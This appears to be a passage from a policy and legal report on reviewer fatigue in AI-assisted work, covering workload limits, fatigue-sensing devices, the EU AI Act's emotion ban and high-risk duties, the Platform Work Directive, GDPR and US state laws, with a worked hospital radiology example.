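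A limit on the queue, such as 40 cases an hour for everyone, requires no data about individual reviewers that could be reused or misread. But the same limit may be comfortable for one reviewer and exhausting for a colleague who uses a screen magnifier and needs a lower one. Managers can also turn a maximum into a target, as some did with limits on truckers' hours. Someone must also decide what happens to cases over the limit. Making them wait loses time or money, while letting the AI decide them reduces oversight.

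People who choose their own breaks can rest when they need to without being measured. The English mammogram readers who kept up their sensitivity over 200 cases could choose their own breaks. But this freedom means little if resting lowers people's pay. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a study of food-delivery riders, cites research showing that piece-rate pay encourages people to skip rest. A timer that reports every idle minute to a supervisor could easily have the same effect.

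When workers hold their own data, they can use a fatigue signal without revealing their fatigue to their employer. The Australian company SmartCap sells a headband that estimates drowsiness from brain waves, mainly for drivers in mining and haulage. A device like this could warn only its wearer, or it could also alert a control room. Warning only the wearer protects the data from being reused for other purposes, but a driver who ignores the warning can kill someone else. The case for sharing an urgent alert is therefore much stronger in a haul truck than at a desk, though the control room's staff don't need a month of readings to respond to one.

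Workers can't easily check a promise to keep the data out of appraisals, and a manager who has seen someone's scores can't forget them. It is easier to verify that the data is deleted at the end of each shift. Giving reviewers a right to override a judgment that they are tired doesn't help with cases they never see. It can also pressure them to insist they are fine, especially if stepping back costs them pay, and they would be easy to blame for an error that followed an override.

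Workers who help to design the system can object to these practices before they start. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a review of 39 studies of software that manages workers, reports that involving workers reduces harm more than transparency does. It also reports that collective representation has won limits on algorithmic control and protected workers' privacy. This fits the finding by Ravid and colleagues that transparency improves attitudes but stress remains. A reviewer who knows how the system calculates a fatigue score still has to work at the pace the system sets, unless they have a say in it.

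## Legal limits on inferring and using workers' fatigue

European law lets an employer estimate how tired a worker is, but restricts how the employer may use the estimate. The rules that deal most directly with assigning work don't apply until December 2027. In the United States, most of the relevant rules come from the states.

### Why fatigue falls outside the emotion ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a worker's consent does not lift it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

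Recital 18 of the Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles, lists states such as anger and satisfaction as emotions but classes pain and fatigue as physical states. It gives the example of a system that detects fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind courts, and a court might hesitate to call the mental fatigue of someone who has checked 300 reports a physical state. Still, the recital uses the word "fatigue" without qualification, so an employer would have the better argument that mental fatigue is not an emotion under the Act.

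Boredom and stress are riskier to infer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list "bored" among the emotions a smartwatch might detect. The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) reject general monitoring of stress at work, even on health and safety grounds. They also limit the safety exception to threats to life and health, excluding threats to property.

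The law distinguishes fatigue from emotion much more sharply than sensors can. Heart rate and brain waves don't reliably separate fatigue from stress or boredom, so two headbands could record the same signals and the ban would cover only the one whose software reports "frustrated" rather than "fatigued".

The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, such data includes keystrokes, posture and movement. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that it excludes the content of written text. An employer could therefore use AI to infer frustration from what a reviewer writes in her comments, but not from the rhythm of her typing. The number of cases she has handled is not biometric data either.

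### When assigning cases becomes high-risk

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but attaches duties to them. Point 4(b) of Annex III classes as high-risk any AI system meant to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats response times and performance ratings as behaviour, but not availability, location or a required licence. One of its examples is a law firm's system that assigns work to lawyers partly by how fast they finished earlier assignments. EDA-L2D, the deferral system that learns when each expert makes mistakes, would fit the category well if an employer used it. FALCON is harder to place because it counts only the cases an expert has completed in the session.

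Under a footnote in the draft, systems that measure fatigue, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk when the employer uses the readings to monitor or evaluate performance, but not when the use is purely for medical or safety purposes. The draft also excludes from the high-risk category systems that support workers without pressing them to produce more, if they alert only the worker. The high-risk duties should therefore apply to a drowsiness headband that sends data to a supervisor's productivity dashboard, but not to one that warns only its wearer.

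Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, points out that systems that profile people can't use this exemption. EU law defines profiling to include predicting someone's health or performance at work, so a personal fatigue score almost certainly counts as profiling.

Under the EU AI Act, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires the system's provider to design it so that those people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override its output and stop it.

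Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention how many cases an overseer handles or how long they have been working. An overseer given 30 seconds per case could argue that the employer has failed to provide the "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time per case that they could cite.

### The postponement to 2027

These high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include managing workers. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It did not delay the emotion ban.

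If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of an unchanged model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private employer who buys an existing fatigue monitor in 2028 could therefore use it for years without these duties applying.

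### Stricter rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps and websites, whether or not they count as employees. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer their state of health. These bans have no safety exception, and the directive has no counterpart to recital 18 of the EU AI Act, which treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. Mental fatigue could easily count as a psychological state under the directive, so a platform may be unable to monitor it in ways that an ordinary employer can.

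Much paid review of AI output could fall under the directive. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, it covers services that operate at least partly online, organise paid work at a customer's request, and use automated monitoring or decisions. A website that pays freelancers to rate chatbot answers would probably qualify, and a company that distributes scans to freelance radiologists might. A hospital with its own radiologists probably would not.

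Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), though several others already had some of the directive's rules. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. Until a state writes the directive into its law, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private platform.

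The Commission wants to regulate algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work and judge workers, in ordinary jobs too. It is preparing a Quality Jobs Act, and The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* reports that the options under consultation include limits on excessive monitoring. The proposal had still not appeared in early December, according to Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità*. Once it does, Parliament and the member states will still have to agree on a text.

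Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that the gap is serious because a system can satisfy privacy law and still set unreasonable targets. This also applies to fatigue monitoring.

### Health data and consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to every employer in the EU that keeps electronic records of workers' fatigue. It gives special protection to health data, which an employer may process only on specific grounds, such as a duty under employment law or the needs of occupational medicine.

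Heart-rate or sleep readings collected over a month are probably health data under the GDPR, but a count of cases reviewed since lunch almost certainly isn't. The regulation does not specify whether a fatigue score is health data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive if it indirectly reveals a protected fact. A score that falls every afternoon because of a reviewer's medication might reveal such a fact, even if the software only measures typing.

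Explicit consent is one of the legal grounds for processing health data, but employers can rarely rely on it. European data-protection authorities hold that workers can seldom refuse freely because they may fear the consequences. Employers must state a purpose when they collect the data and can't later use it for an incompatible one, so it is hard to justify using safety readings as evidence for dismissal. High-risk processing also requires a written impact assessment.

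### Where the law requires employers to manage fatigue

Transport law goes much further, because a tired pilot or driver can kill people. EU rules normally cap a pilot's flight duty at 13 hours a day, with lower caps for night starts or days with many flights. A pilot who is too tired must not fly. Airlines that want to deviate from some of the standard limits need a fatigue risk management system approved by the regulator. Under such a system, the airline collects rosters, pilots' fatigue reports and sometimes sleep data, forecasts where fatigue will build up, changes the schedule, and checks whether the change worked.

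EU truck drivers may normally drive for up to nine hours a day and must take 45 minutes of breaks after four and a half hours of driving. New cars, vans, trucks and buses must also have a system that warns drowsy drivers. The system must delete its data immediately after processing and must not share it with third parties.

Only general workplace laws protect people who review AI output. The EU's Working Time Directive requires 11 hours of rest a day and a break in any working day over six hours. It also limits the average week to 48 hours, though some countries let workers opt out of this limit. Safety law requires employers to reduce monotonous and fixed-pace work. A directive on display screens requires breaks or changes of activity and forbids the use of software to monitor workers without their knowledge. None of these laws limits how many cases a reviewer handles per hour or requires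 employers to find out whether tired reviewers miss more errors.

In the United States, federal rules let a person examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by microscope in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. Under federal guidance, a slide counts as half if the person checks only the areas that a computer selected, and as one and a half if they go on to examine the whole slide. The limit thus applies to cumulative workload, weighted by effort, and covers people who work with machine output. The rules forbid laboratories from using the limit as a performance target.

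### US state measures

Federal law sets no maximum working week for most adults and does not require breaks, so workers depend heavily on state law.

- **Quotas.** Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to disclose their quotas in writing, and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking meal, rest or toilet breaks. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. They don't cover people who review AI output at a desk.
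- **Monitoring.** New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring, but don't stop them from doing it. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, which can affect drowsiness cameras.
- **Automated decisions.** From January 2027, California privacy regulations will require many companies to notify employees before automated systems assign their work with little human involvement.

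Two broader California bills did not become law in 2025. In October, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. He objected that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. AB 1221, which would have banned workplace surveillance tools that use emotion recognition, stalled in the legislature.

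### A hospital that spares a tired radiologist

Suppose a hospital in the EU buys software that estimates how tired each radiologist is and sends fewer scans to anyone above a threshold. Which rules apply depends on how the software estimates fatigue. The entries below are judgements, because courts have not settled most of these points.

| Basis for the estimate | Emotion ban | High-risk duties | Health data |
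|---|---|---|---|
| Cases done, with one limit for everyone | Does not apply | Probably don't apply | No |
| Each person's speed and mistakes | Does not apply | Probably apply | Arguable |
| A camera that detects drowsiness | Does not apply | Probably apply | Probably |
| Stress or boredom, from face or voice | Probably applies | Irrelevant if banned | Probably |

The European Commission's draft excludes systems used "purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons", and the hospital might argue that the second and third designs qualify because they serve patient safety. It would lose that argument if it also used the scores for appraisal, and would weaken it by using the software to clear the queue faster. The software also allocates tasks by individual behaviour, which the Act lists separately from monitoring. The hospital would be wise to plan for the high-risk duties.

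If the hospital installed the software today, those duties would not yet apply. A private hospital could still avoid them after December 2027, as long as the software's design did not change significantly. A public hospital, if it counts as a public authority, would have until August 2030 to comply.

The GDPR would apply from the first day. The hospital could not safely rely on the radiologist's consent and would have to tell her what data it collected and why. If she were paid per scan and the software cut her cases without human involvement, she could probably demand that a person review the decision.

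If a hospital gives a radiologist fewer scans because she seems tired, it must also decide who reads the rest. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people can oversee the AI that reads scans, but it doesn't require a person to read each one. For x-rays and CT scans, EU radiation-protection law makes a practitioner responsible for clinically evaluating the result, so the hospital would struggle to justify leaving those to AI alone. That law doesn't cover MRI and ultrasound, because they don't use ionising radiation.

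None of these rules would entitle the radiologist to go home when the software classified her as tired. The Working Time Directive lets countries relax its daily rest rules for hospitals, usually in return for equivalent rest later, so her hospital could lawfully assign her fewer scans and still require her to finish a long night shift.
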